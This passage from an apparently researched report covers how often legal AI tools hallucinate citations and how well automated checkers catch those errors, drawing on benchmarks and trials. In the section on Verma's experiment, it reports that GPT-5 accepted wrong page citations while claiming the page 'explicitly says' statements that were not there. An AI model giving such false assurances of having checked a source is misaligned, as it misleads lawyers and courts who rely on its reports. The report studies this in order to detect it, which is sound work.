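Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers really ask, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. It suggested that the study asked kinds of questions that its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were not a typical sample. They chose hard ones to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and only the vendors know what customers ask. But unusual questions can't fully explain the errors, because the tools did best on false-premise questions, which are perhaps the least realistic in the set, and still hallucinated often on general legal research.

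Both figures could be right, since the two groups used different questions and may have defined accuracy differently. Outsiders can't tell, because the company has not published its test data. Dahn reported in August 2024 that customers had asked the tool over 1.5 million questions. Even at the company's figure of 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. It also said that "linked" means the user can open the reference, and that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate. Magesh and colleagues reply that under this definition a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer and still be "hallucination-free". They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year had begun.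 Despite its objections, the company promoted the study's comparison with its rival in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

These products have changed a great deal. LexisNexis released a new version of its system just as the original testing ended. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) points out that LexisNexis's Protégé dates from January 2025 and Westlaw's current CoCounsel from August 2025, so the study covers neither. The 17% and 33% figures are best read as describing the products in early 2024. Errors still occur. The lawyer in *Farris*, whose brief contained false quotations from real authorities, seems to have used CoCounsel after August 2025. Demir also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for statements of law and not checking them before filing. But we can't work out the error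 rate from such cases.

### Later tests

The main later test of commercial tools is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Vals AI, a benchmarking company, collected 200 questions about American law from law firms and dropped one because it contained a mistake. In July 2025 it put the rest to three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

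The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. On citation quality, the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT.

This result weakens the case for tools that answer only from a closed legal collection. The test compared retrieval from specialist legal collections with retrieval by ChatGPT, which could search the open web. The specialist collections improved the citations much more than the answers. On questions that needed the latest information, ChatGPT had better citations, probably because the legal products often search only their own databases.

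Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with minor errors could still earn two, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. It could mean that four fifths of the answers were faultless and the rest earned no points, or that two fifths were faultless and the rest had minor errors. A citation to law that had since changed could also earn two of three points.

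Retrieval was still a problem. One question asked whether California law lets a buyer undo a deal, or claim triple damages, if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that this was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they thought it was about real estate, failed to find the right sections of the Corporations Code, or both. Vals AI had told the products to search California law, which a user might not think to do.

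Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw took part in the test, so it didn't settle the argument over them. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* criticised the absence of all the market leaders. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the results may favour companies that expected to do well. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

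In 2026, Vals AI's Legal Research Bench took a stricter approach. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training frontier models, a model searches case law and the web, then writes an answer that graders compare with a list of about nine required points on average. An answer that misses one point fails, because a partly correct legal answer can read well and still leave out something critical. If errors were independent, a model with a 95% chance of getting each of nine points right would pass only about 63% of the time.

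Scoring rules like this can greatly affect a model's score. Harvey (2026), a legal AI company, reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on one of its benchmarks and 2.5% on another, which gives no partial credit. The tasks also differ, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who sees a vendor's accuracy figure should ask how mostly right answers were scored.

Legal Research Bench tests models equipped with search tools, not the assistants that publishers sell. Afane and colleagues tested Westlaw's survey tool in 2026, but that is a separate product. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that independent tests appear slowly while the products change fast. The tests also measure different things. A careful buyer of the current LexisNexis or Westlaw assistant therefore has to run their own test or rely on the vendors' figures.

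### What a working link proves

A working link proves that the cited document exists. Most of the sanctioned errors in Charlotin's database involve invented authorities, and a lawyer who cited only documents opened through working links would avoid nearly all of those errors.

A link to a document does not prove that the document supports the sentence citing it. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen the same problem in the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. A tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might answer that the courts are split and cite a case that does not support that answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support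 also depends on facts outside the cited passage, such as the jurisdiction and the date.

Dahn is right that opening the source will expose many of these errors, but people have to open it. In Economist Enterprise's *The burden of proof*, a feature advertising LexisNexis, even the company's chief technology officer worries that users may stop questioning AI, much as drivers stopped questioning their navigation apps.

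A link also does not prove that the tool found everything relevant. Dahn concedes that when an answer is entirely wrong, reviewing the cited sources "does not always resolve the issue". A reader who checks the answer about the mobile home will find that the link works and that section 14 does let tenants withhold rent. To discover the error, the reader has to look up "dwelling" in section 2, which the tool neither cited nor passed to the model.

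## The view that software should check the citations

Supporters of automated checking first point to the volume of legal documents, which language models have made much faster to write, while the sources still take just as long to read. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, about twice the total of early 2026.

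Each document also takes longer to check than it used to. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The newer versions put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which a lawyer is more likely to have to look up. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited over 500 times elsewhere, but for one version of GPT-4o the median was 105.

If the writer doesn't check the citations, the other side's lawyers or the judges and their clerks have to. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the same research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that American federal courts already had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025.

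The other argument is that software doesn't get tired. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations, and few people would check the last as carefully as the first. Their software also found more than ten slips by lawyers in briefs from before ChatGPT. One brief, for example, cited volume 216 of a series of reports for a case in volume 276.

People who hold this view usually want to keep a human reader. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could flag likely errors for a lawyer or a court clerk to check. How much time this saves depends on how many errors the software misses and how many sound citations it flags.

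### From a lookup to an agent

A court filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322, for the statement that "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance". This citation refers to page 322 of volume 217 of Federal Rules Decisions, in a case that begins on page 309. The case exists and the citation is correct, but Verma notes that the quoted words do not appear in the opinion.

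The simplest kind of checker looks the citation up in a database. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and offers a lookup against more than 18 million citations. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the software finds anything in a text that looks like a citation, splits it into volume, series and page, and searches for a match. It can report that it found one case, several or none, or that it doesn't recognise the series (the documentation's example is "33 Umbrella 422"). Software can then compare the name of the case it found with the name in the brief, which exposes a real citation number attached to an invented case, but the *Zubulake* citation passes both tests.

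A lookup is fast and cheap, but it can't distinguish an invented case from a real one that the database lacks. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a reviewer's trial of a checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker flagged the citations the reviewer had made up, but it gave the same message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number, and it rejected other real cases because the brief had abbreviated their names.

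A second kind of checker fetches the opinion and searches it for the quoted words, which would expose the *Zubulake* quotation immediately. Deciding how strict the search should be is difficult, because requiring an exact match rejects harmless differences, such as "factchecking" for "fact checking", while allowing a loose match may miss a changed word.

Most claims about the law are paraphrases, so there are no exact words to search for. A third kind of checker therefore gives a language model the claim and the source and asks whether the source supports the claim. The model needs the actual source because language models recall citations very poorly. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without a database, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing case citations. The lawyer in *Noland* ran a brief through several AI tools to check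 for errors and still filed 21 fabricated quotations, which suggests those tools weren't comparing the quotations with the opinions.

An agentic checker combines all these methods. A model decides what to look up, reads the result and chooses the next step until it can give a verdict. Liu and colleagues built one that could choose among eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or searching within an opinion. It also kept a running list of the citations, quotations and claims in the text, and marked each as correct, false or still open.

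In one test, the text cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. The "WL" number is Westlaw's own, and CourtListener had no match. The agent then searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number, and accepted the citation. In another test, the agent found the right opinion and both of the quotations attributed to it, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. The agent was still looking for a copy that did at step 28, and it eventually left the page number unresolved instead of calling it wrong.

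Checkers like this are becoming easy to get. O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, announces a free connector that lets Claude and other AI assistants search the database. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks the case citations in a document in about eight minutes. Its developers tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement doesn't give an error rate.

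### Five kinds of planted error

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well checkers work. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 language-model descriptions of what a case decided and checked these by hand against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. About a quarter of the benchmark's 4,499 citations contain an error.

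The errors fall into five types, which the researchers drew from real filings. The table's last three columns give an agentic checker's recall with three of the models they tested.

| Type of error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Random numbers in a made-up series of reports | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Mismatched name | The name or number of a different real case | 100% | 100% | 49% |
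| Wrong pinpoint | An earlier page of the same case | 53% | 19% | 19% |
| Misquotation | Synonyms for one or two of the quoted words | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Misrepresentation | A model's altered version of what the case decided | 83% | 60% | 46% |

The nonexistent citations were easier to catch than most real fabrications because the researchers made up the series as well as the numbers, so a simple lookup would reject them. An invented case in a real filing often has a number from a real series, and that number may belong to another case. However, such citations are closer to the ones with mismatched names, and GPT-5 caught all of those too.

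The figure for wrong pinpoints is the least certain. GPT-5's 53% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the researchers' blog post gives 18% instead. Overall recall differs much less, at 82.8% in the blog post and 84.4% in the paper.

In the paper, GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. Without tools, the same model found only 58.2% of the errors, at a slightly lower precision. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and access to CourtListener. It found 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5 with tools, but its precision was much higher, at 76.1%.

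Suppose each checker reviews a set of documents containing 100 errors. At these rates, GPT-5 would find 84 of them and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. GPT-5 would therefore raise about 100 more false alarms to find 21 more errors, or nearly five for each additional error. A lawyer about to file a brief would probably accept that, but an analyst with a rough internal memo might not.

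Errors are rarer in ordinary use than in the benchmark. If the ratio of errors to sound citations were a fifth of the benchmark's, and the checkers performed as they did there, precision would fall to about 12% for GPT-5 and 39% for Claude Code.

Claude Code also missed about 6% of the nonexistent citations and 16% of the mismatched names, although a plain lookup should catch nearly all of both. One possible reason is that Claude Code tries to find a case by its content when CourtListener doesn't recognise the number. It may then confirm that the case exists without verifying the number.

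### Running out of steps, and out of database

Software can run out of steps before it finishes checking citations. The researchers allowed 30 steps for each excerpt, and GPT-5 used them all on 29.5% of excerpts, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. They attribute 37% of the errors that GPT-5 missed to this limit. In about 40% of excerpts, GPT-5 repeated a lookup, often after reaching a dead end, when it should have concluded that the citation was false.

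Another 31% of the misses came from unreliable behaviour. The agent sometimes stopped before it had checked everything, overlooked a quotation or claim, or gave its answer in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues expect both problems to be worse in long briefs, where people most need the help.

Many of the false alarms come from gaps in the database. The researchers collected briefs that lawyers wrote before ChatGPT existed. These contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, most of which used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A checker that treats every failed lookup as a fabrication would therefore wrongly flag about 10% of the citations in these briefs.

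The test set included 132 of these missing citations, all of them valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged 11%. The better checkers seem to allow for real cases being absent from CourtListener, and they check other sources before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources and left another 33 undecided.

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has all of them. The federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Software without a subscription has the same trouble looking up cases as a person without one. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII doesn't let AI agents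 search it, so an automated checker can't use it.

Finding the opinion doesn't show whether it is still good law. To check that, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Hicks says Free Law Project is building a free citator, but for now a user needs a commercial subscription.

Page numbers are often missing too, because many of them come from commercial publishers' editions. About 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor results on pinpoint citations entirely to this lack of access.

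### With the cited page in front of the model

Verma's experiment, published in August 2026, tests that explanation because it gave the models the text of the cited page. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some unchanged and altered the others by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case cited nearby in the same document, or changing only the page number. Verma then asked fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether each citation supported the claim, and why.

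The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught 74% to 93% of the citations to the wrong case when that case was cited nearby, which Verma could test only in court opinions. But they caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pinpoints in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. GPT-5 missed about 45% of the wrong pinpoints in opinions and 23% in briefs. It often fails even when it has the page, so missing page numbers can't fully explain its trouble with pinpoints.

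The models tended to accept a page as support if it was on the same topic, and another page of the same case usually concerns the same dispute. One passage quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements "in context" and cited page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the source "explicitly says" something close to the rule.

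In roughly two thirds of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong pinpoint, its explanation attributed a statement to the page that was not there. Such an explanation can be worse than none, because a lawyer who reads it will probably think the model has checked the page. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong pinpoint for a passage with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of those errors, so it is worth running one whatever the model concludes.

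Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It told the models to check that any quoted words appeared in the source, not to accept a source just because it was about the right subject, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something they couldn't find there. The table shows the results for five of the configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pinpoints caught | Sound citations flagged | Caught with stricter prompt | Flagged with stricter prompt |
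|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 43.7% | 82.6% | 64.2% |

With the original prompt, false positive rates across the fourteen configurations ranged from 4.1% to 43.7% on court opinions and from 5.4% to 52.0% on briefs. The stricter prompt caught more wrong pinpoints with every model, but it raised every false positive rate. Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more sceptical of all citations, not more selective. That describes GPT-4o-mini fairly, since it flagged nearly two thirds of the sound citations. It seems too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the errors while its false positive rate rose by only one point. On briefs,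 it caught 23 points more, and its false positive rate rose by less than two.

Verma uses wrong page numbers as a controlled way to produce a source that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. This is often a serious error, although a wrong page number can also be a trivial slip, so these results may sound worse than they are. The Michigan sentence about food-stamp debts also cites a related source that doesn't support it, a section on sharing data.

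Some apparent misses may also be correct answers, because a different page can support the same claim by chance. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

Neither experiment includes the newest models. They may do better, but newer models didn't always beat older ones in Verma's results. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught 48.5% of the wrong pinpoints, fewer than the older GPT-5. Extended reasoning raised this to 59.8% and slightly reduced false alarms.

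### The gap for statutes and regulations

Both experiments test only citations to cases. Verma filtered out statutes and regulations and left them for future work. Free Law Project's lookup doesn't cover statutes either. An analyst who ran a memo full of citations to statutes through it would get no warnings about them, and might assume they had passed the check.

Errors of this kind do turn up in court. Charlotin lists a Canadian lawyer who relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that doesn't exist, a lawyer in California who misquoted section 988(c) of the state's Civil Code, and a lawyer in Colorado who cited repealed law. Searching a database of cases would not have exposed any of these errors.

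In some ways statutes should be easier to check. Governments publish most of their codes online for free, and a section number doesn't depend on a publisher's page layout. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an automatic check on the statutes a model cites in its reasoning. The software finds the real statute closest in meaning to the one cited. The citation passes only if the name and number match and the model's version of the text appears word for word in the official one. But the researchers use the share of citations that pass as a training reward, which doesn't tell us how many bad citations the check lets through.

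Checking whether a statute supports a claim is harder, because the answer may depend on a provision that nobody cited. A model that compared the wrong answer about the mobile home with section 14 would probably approve it, because the definition that matters is in section 2. An agentic checker could look up the definition, but only if it identified "dwelling" as a word that might have a special meaning, so it can repeat the mistake of the tool it is checking.

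Some commercial products claim to cover legislation. Counsel Stack's *Citation Verification API* offers to check statutes, regulations and cases for the federal government and all 50 states. It advertises more than 40 categories of error and an average response time of about 45 seconds, neither of which measures its accuracy.

No published test seems to measure how many errors any checker finds in citations to American statutes or regulations. GPT-5's 84% recall is for cases, and recall for statutes could be higher or lower. An analyst could get a rough estimate by using the method of Liu and colleagues on a small scale, planting 30 or 40 known errors in old memos' citations to statutes and regulations and counting how many the checker finds.

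### Courts still want a person to check

Courts have so far responded to false citations mainly by telling people to check them. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a similar rule from Connecticut's state judges. Lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces, or risk losing the case. Under either rule, a lawyer can still run citation-checking software first, but a clean report presumably doesn't count as human review.

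Liu and colleagues would like courts to use the software themselves to flag likely problems when someone files a document, or just before. They point to Los Angeles County, which has worked with Stanford on AI tools that screen default judgments (rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit) for defects. This shows that at least one court system is willing to use software for an initial review, though of judgments rather than citations.

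A court that checked citations with a plain lookup would have to investigate a "not found" result before assuming the citation was fake. About one in ten of the citations in those appeals briefs would return that result, and a person without a Westlaw subscription might be unable to prove that the case exists.

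## The view that full checking costs more than the tool saves

Courts, publishers and the makers of checking software all leave some of the checking to a person, which may use up the time the tool saved. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, they face a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so its net value to them is often negligible.

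Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, starts from two flaws in AI models. The models can't distinguish true statements from false ones, and users can't see how they reached an answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty and must not mislead a court, so they can't pass on a model's statements unchecked. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that the technology is useful in some contexts.

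### The paradox in minutes

Yuvaraj values a tool by subtraction. He takes the savings in time and money and subtracts the cost of checking the output by hand. Counting only time, the tool is worth using if:

time saved on research and drafting > time spent checking

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a lawyer who asks a model to do research that would normally take 10 hours and gets an answer with 25 citations. The lawyer must check that each case exists and supports the point it is cited for, which by the article's guess could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation.

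Suppose writing the prompts and waiting for the answer takes half an hour. The tool has then saved 570 minutes before any checking, so the lawyer breaks even if each citation takes about 23 minutes to check. The lawyer finishes about an hour and a half early if each citation takes 19 minutes, and more than seven hours early if each takes five.

Nobody disputes that the tool's net benefit is the time it saves minus the time spent checking its output. The controversial claim is that checking takes longer as the tool saves more time. Yuvaraj argues that as lawyers trust AI more, its mistakes do more harm to their clients, so checking becomes more important. This explains why checking matters more, but not why it takes longer. A better reason is that there is more to check, since Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and choose more obscure cases.

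Yuvaraj also doubts that automation reduces the work of checking, because the checker may have the same two flaws. That objection is fair for a model that judges whether a case supports a claim, but it doesn't apply to a database lookup, which anyone can follow and which returns only what the database contains.

### Reading that the researcher would do anyway

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that Yuvaraj has no timings to show that checking a case takes longer when AI found it. A reader replied that Yuvaraj doesn't need timings, because a researcher can spend a long time hunting for a case that doesn't exist, which isn't a problem with textbooks.

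In the example, the 10 hours of manual research come to 24 minutes per citation, including reading the authorities. Suppose finding each authority takes 9 of those minutes and reading it takes 15. A researcher using the tool still has to read the authorities, so the tool can save at most the 225 minutes spent finding them. Half an hour of prompting reduces that saving to 195 minutes.

This assumes that all 25 citations are sound. If a bad one takes 20 minutes to rule out and another 24 to replace by hand, it takes 29 minutes longer than a sound one. With five bad citations, the saving falls to 50 minutes, and with seven, the tool is slower than working by hand. These times are invented, but the saving depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how fast people read.

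The calculation also leaves out the time spent searching for authorities the tool missed. *From Process to Evidence* points out that an answer doesn't show what it omits, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. If the researcher spends three hours on a separate search, even a flawless answer saves only 15 minutes.

The paradox is therefore most convincing for a single high-stakes opinion in an unfamiliar field. One missing exception could decide the outcome, so the researcher has to look for omissions, and has to learn the field to know what might be missing.

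This view is less convincing when a provision is hard to find but quick to confirm. Utah's rule on part-time work, for example, is outside the statute, so a researcher could spend an afternoon reading the statute and never see it. Someone who has the rule's number can read it in minutes. The view is also weak when omissions don't matter, such as when an analyst needs only one example of a state with a certain rule. It is harder to say whether the view holds for a fifty-state survey, because doing one by hand takes so much labour but an incomplete one can mislead.

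### What happened when law students used the tools

Some of the best evidence against the paradox comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026). In October 2024, the researchers gave six tasks to upper-level law students at two American universities. The working paper of March 2025 reported 127 participants. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version, but Clio sells one of the tools in the trial, so it is not a neutral source.

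According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the students analysed a complaint and wrote a client email, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a letter about a covenant not to compete. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model; and two without AI. Graders who didn't know which tool a student had used scored the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

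The table gives the working paper's results, which LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) also reports. The percentages compare using each tool with using no AI.

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks that improved | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher | baseline |
| Time, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less | baseline |
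| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. These figures are larger than the time savings because it defines productivity as quality divided by minutes, so a student who writes a 10% better memo in 20% less time counts as 37.5% more productive. The time savings are the better test of the paradox.

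Those savings account for some checking, but we don't know how much. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), measures time as the minutes students said each task took. That total includes any checking they did, but the registration lists no separate measure of it. The 11 hallucinations left in the o1-preview work suggest that the students didn't check everything. They also weren't submitting their work to a judge. The trial is good evidence that the tools save time when people check as much as they choose to, but it doesn't show whether they still save time when people read every authority.

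The Vincent AI results still count somewhat against Yuvaraj's view. Students who used the tool were faster, and their work contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. However, the hallucination counts, three and four, are small, and Vincent AI made the work less accurate on one task.

Students using o1-preview worked faster but left more hallucinations in their work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests dividing the minutes saved by the number of extra errors to find how long each error can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. If all 127 students finished, each condition covered 254 pieces of work, so the seven extra hallucinations with o1-preview come to about 2.8 per 100 pieces. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and the tool saves 20% of that, or 24 minutes. The tool then saves time overall if an extra hallucination takes less than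 about 14.5 hours to fix. That is probably true of an internal memo, but perhaps not of a court filing like the one in *Farris*.

A later trial at Minnesota tested students in an unfamiliar field. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes how about 100 students summarised the law on an obscure kind of property restriction, using five sources that the researchers supplied. Those who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better memos in less time than those who didn't, and did better on a later task without AI. So an unfamiliar field alone doesn't produce the paradox. But these students had an easier task than most researchers, because they didn't have to find sources and had a fixed amount to read. When both groups had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI, many of the memos got slightly worse.

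### How long checking takes

Estimates of checking time vary widely. Clio says that a lawyer with linked citations can often review the source "in seconds per claim". At 30 seconds each, the 25 citations in the example would take under 15 minutes, compared with the eight hours in Above the Law's hypothetical. Neither figure was measured. Clio's estimate is believable for opening a source and finding a quotation, but not for discovering that the Michigan section on sharing data gives no power to deduct food-stamp debts.

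LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that 38% of those who personally use generative AI say it saves them one to five hours a week, and another 23% say it saves more. These are users' own estimates, and they don't show how long anyone spent checking, so surveys also don't settle whether full checking takes longer than the tool saves. There seem to be no published timings from 2026 of lawyers checking AI research.

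The closest figures come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, which is not specific to law. According to Lijo, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If experts review everything, even an instant and perfect model can make them only 3.7 times as fast.

GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, only 11% less than working by hand. This small saving is close to what Yuvaraj predicts. But if the failed drafts need almost no repair, the expert works about 3.6 times as fast as by hand. Both estimates include 109 minutes for checking, which is how long the graders took. A lawyer looking for false citations might need more or less time.

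### Checking in proportion to risk

Researchers can check more where an error is more likely or would do more harm, rather than checking everything or giving up on the tool. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 takes this position. *From Process to Evidence* quotes it as saying that the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task.

The best argument for this view is that checking time is limited, and time spent on harmless details leaves less for the claim that decides the case. In principle, a check is worth doing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time a missed error would lose, exceeds the time the check takes. In Lijo's example, a full check of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes, so checking is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. If a missed error lost only 60 minutes, the threshold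 would be 45%. The same draft could therefore deserve a full check before it goes to a client but only a quick look before an informal discussion.

Citations also differ in importance. Verma found that about 70% of the citations in court opinions and briefs directly support a legal claim, while the rest record a case's history or add background. A reader short of time could check the supporting citations first.

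### Not knowing where to look

To use this approach, an analyst has to know how often a particular tool gets a particular kind of question wrong. *From Process to Evidence* argues that there is almost no evidence about this. Studies have measured how often certain tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how likely a user was to notice them. The New York State Bar Association concedes that independent benchmarks are not available, yet its guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability.

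A model's confidence is a poor substitute for full checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles but badly on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%. An analyst who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed these errors.

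Lijo tested how giving a checker the wrong error rate affects its checking. An AI model reviewed 40 financial briefs drafted by another model, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when the prompt gave the true rate. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 briefs, and 22.5% of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. By the prompt's time estimates, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. People may not follow the numbers as literally, but a person who believed the 3% figure would also have a good reason to skip the check.

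Underestimating a tool's reliability wastes less time than overestimating it. In the example Lijo uses to illustrate a mathematical model of checking, someone who overestimates reliability tenfold can lose about 34 minutes per draft, while someone who underestimates it tenfold loses about seven. This favours starting with full checks and reducing them only after the tool has proved reliable on that kind of task, which can take hundreds of error-free drafts if the consequences of an error are serious.

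Analysts have some idea of where errors cluster, such as in recently amended statutes, definitions in distant sections, and rules found in regulations instead of statutes. But they know this only from errors that somebody found. An analyst who stops checking summaries of old, stable statutes because no errors have turned up there won't find out if errors start to appear, unless the analyst still checks a few at random.

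## How often current models misstate the law

An analyst who wants to check summaries in proportion to risk needs an error rate, but published rates run from about 1% to over 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in the tests rather than in the quality of the models. The tests use different tasks, define errors differently, and only some let the model search. Some count errors per citation, others per claim or per whole answer.

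### One set of answers, three error rates

The test closest to ordinary statutory research is probably the one by Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) in *Place Matters*. They turned 100 posts from a Reddit legal advice forum into short scenarios about housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic, and set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer the question, cite a law with a pinpoint reference, and summarise the cited passage. Two lawyers on the team then looked up the references.

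Of the 900 answers, 54% contained an error, but a third of those errors were minor. One answer, for example, correctly gave the deadline for a California landlord to return a deposit as 21 days, but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). Major errors appeared in 36% of answers. One answer about a defendant who flees cited a section of a New South Wales statute as giving courts the power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about offenders who challenge the revocation of their parole. Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that does not exist.

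The error rate for the same answers is therefore 54%, 36% or 0.5%, depending on what counts as an error. The 0.5% figure counts only invented statutes.

The error rate also depends on whether it includes answers that cite no law. Seventy-five of Gemini's 300 answers were that no written law applied, and the lawyers counted none of these as errors. Gemini's error rate was 53% across all its answers, about the same as the other two models, but 71% when it cited a law, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

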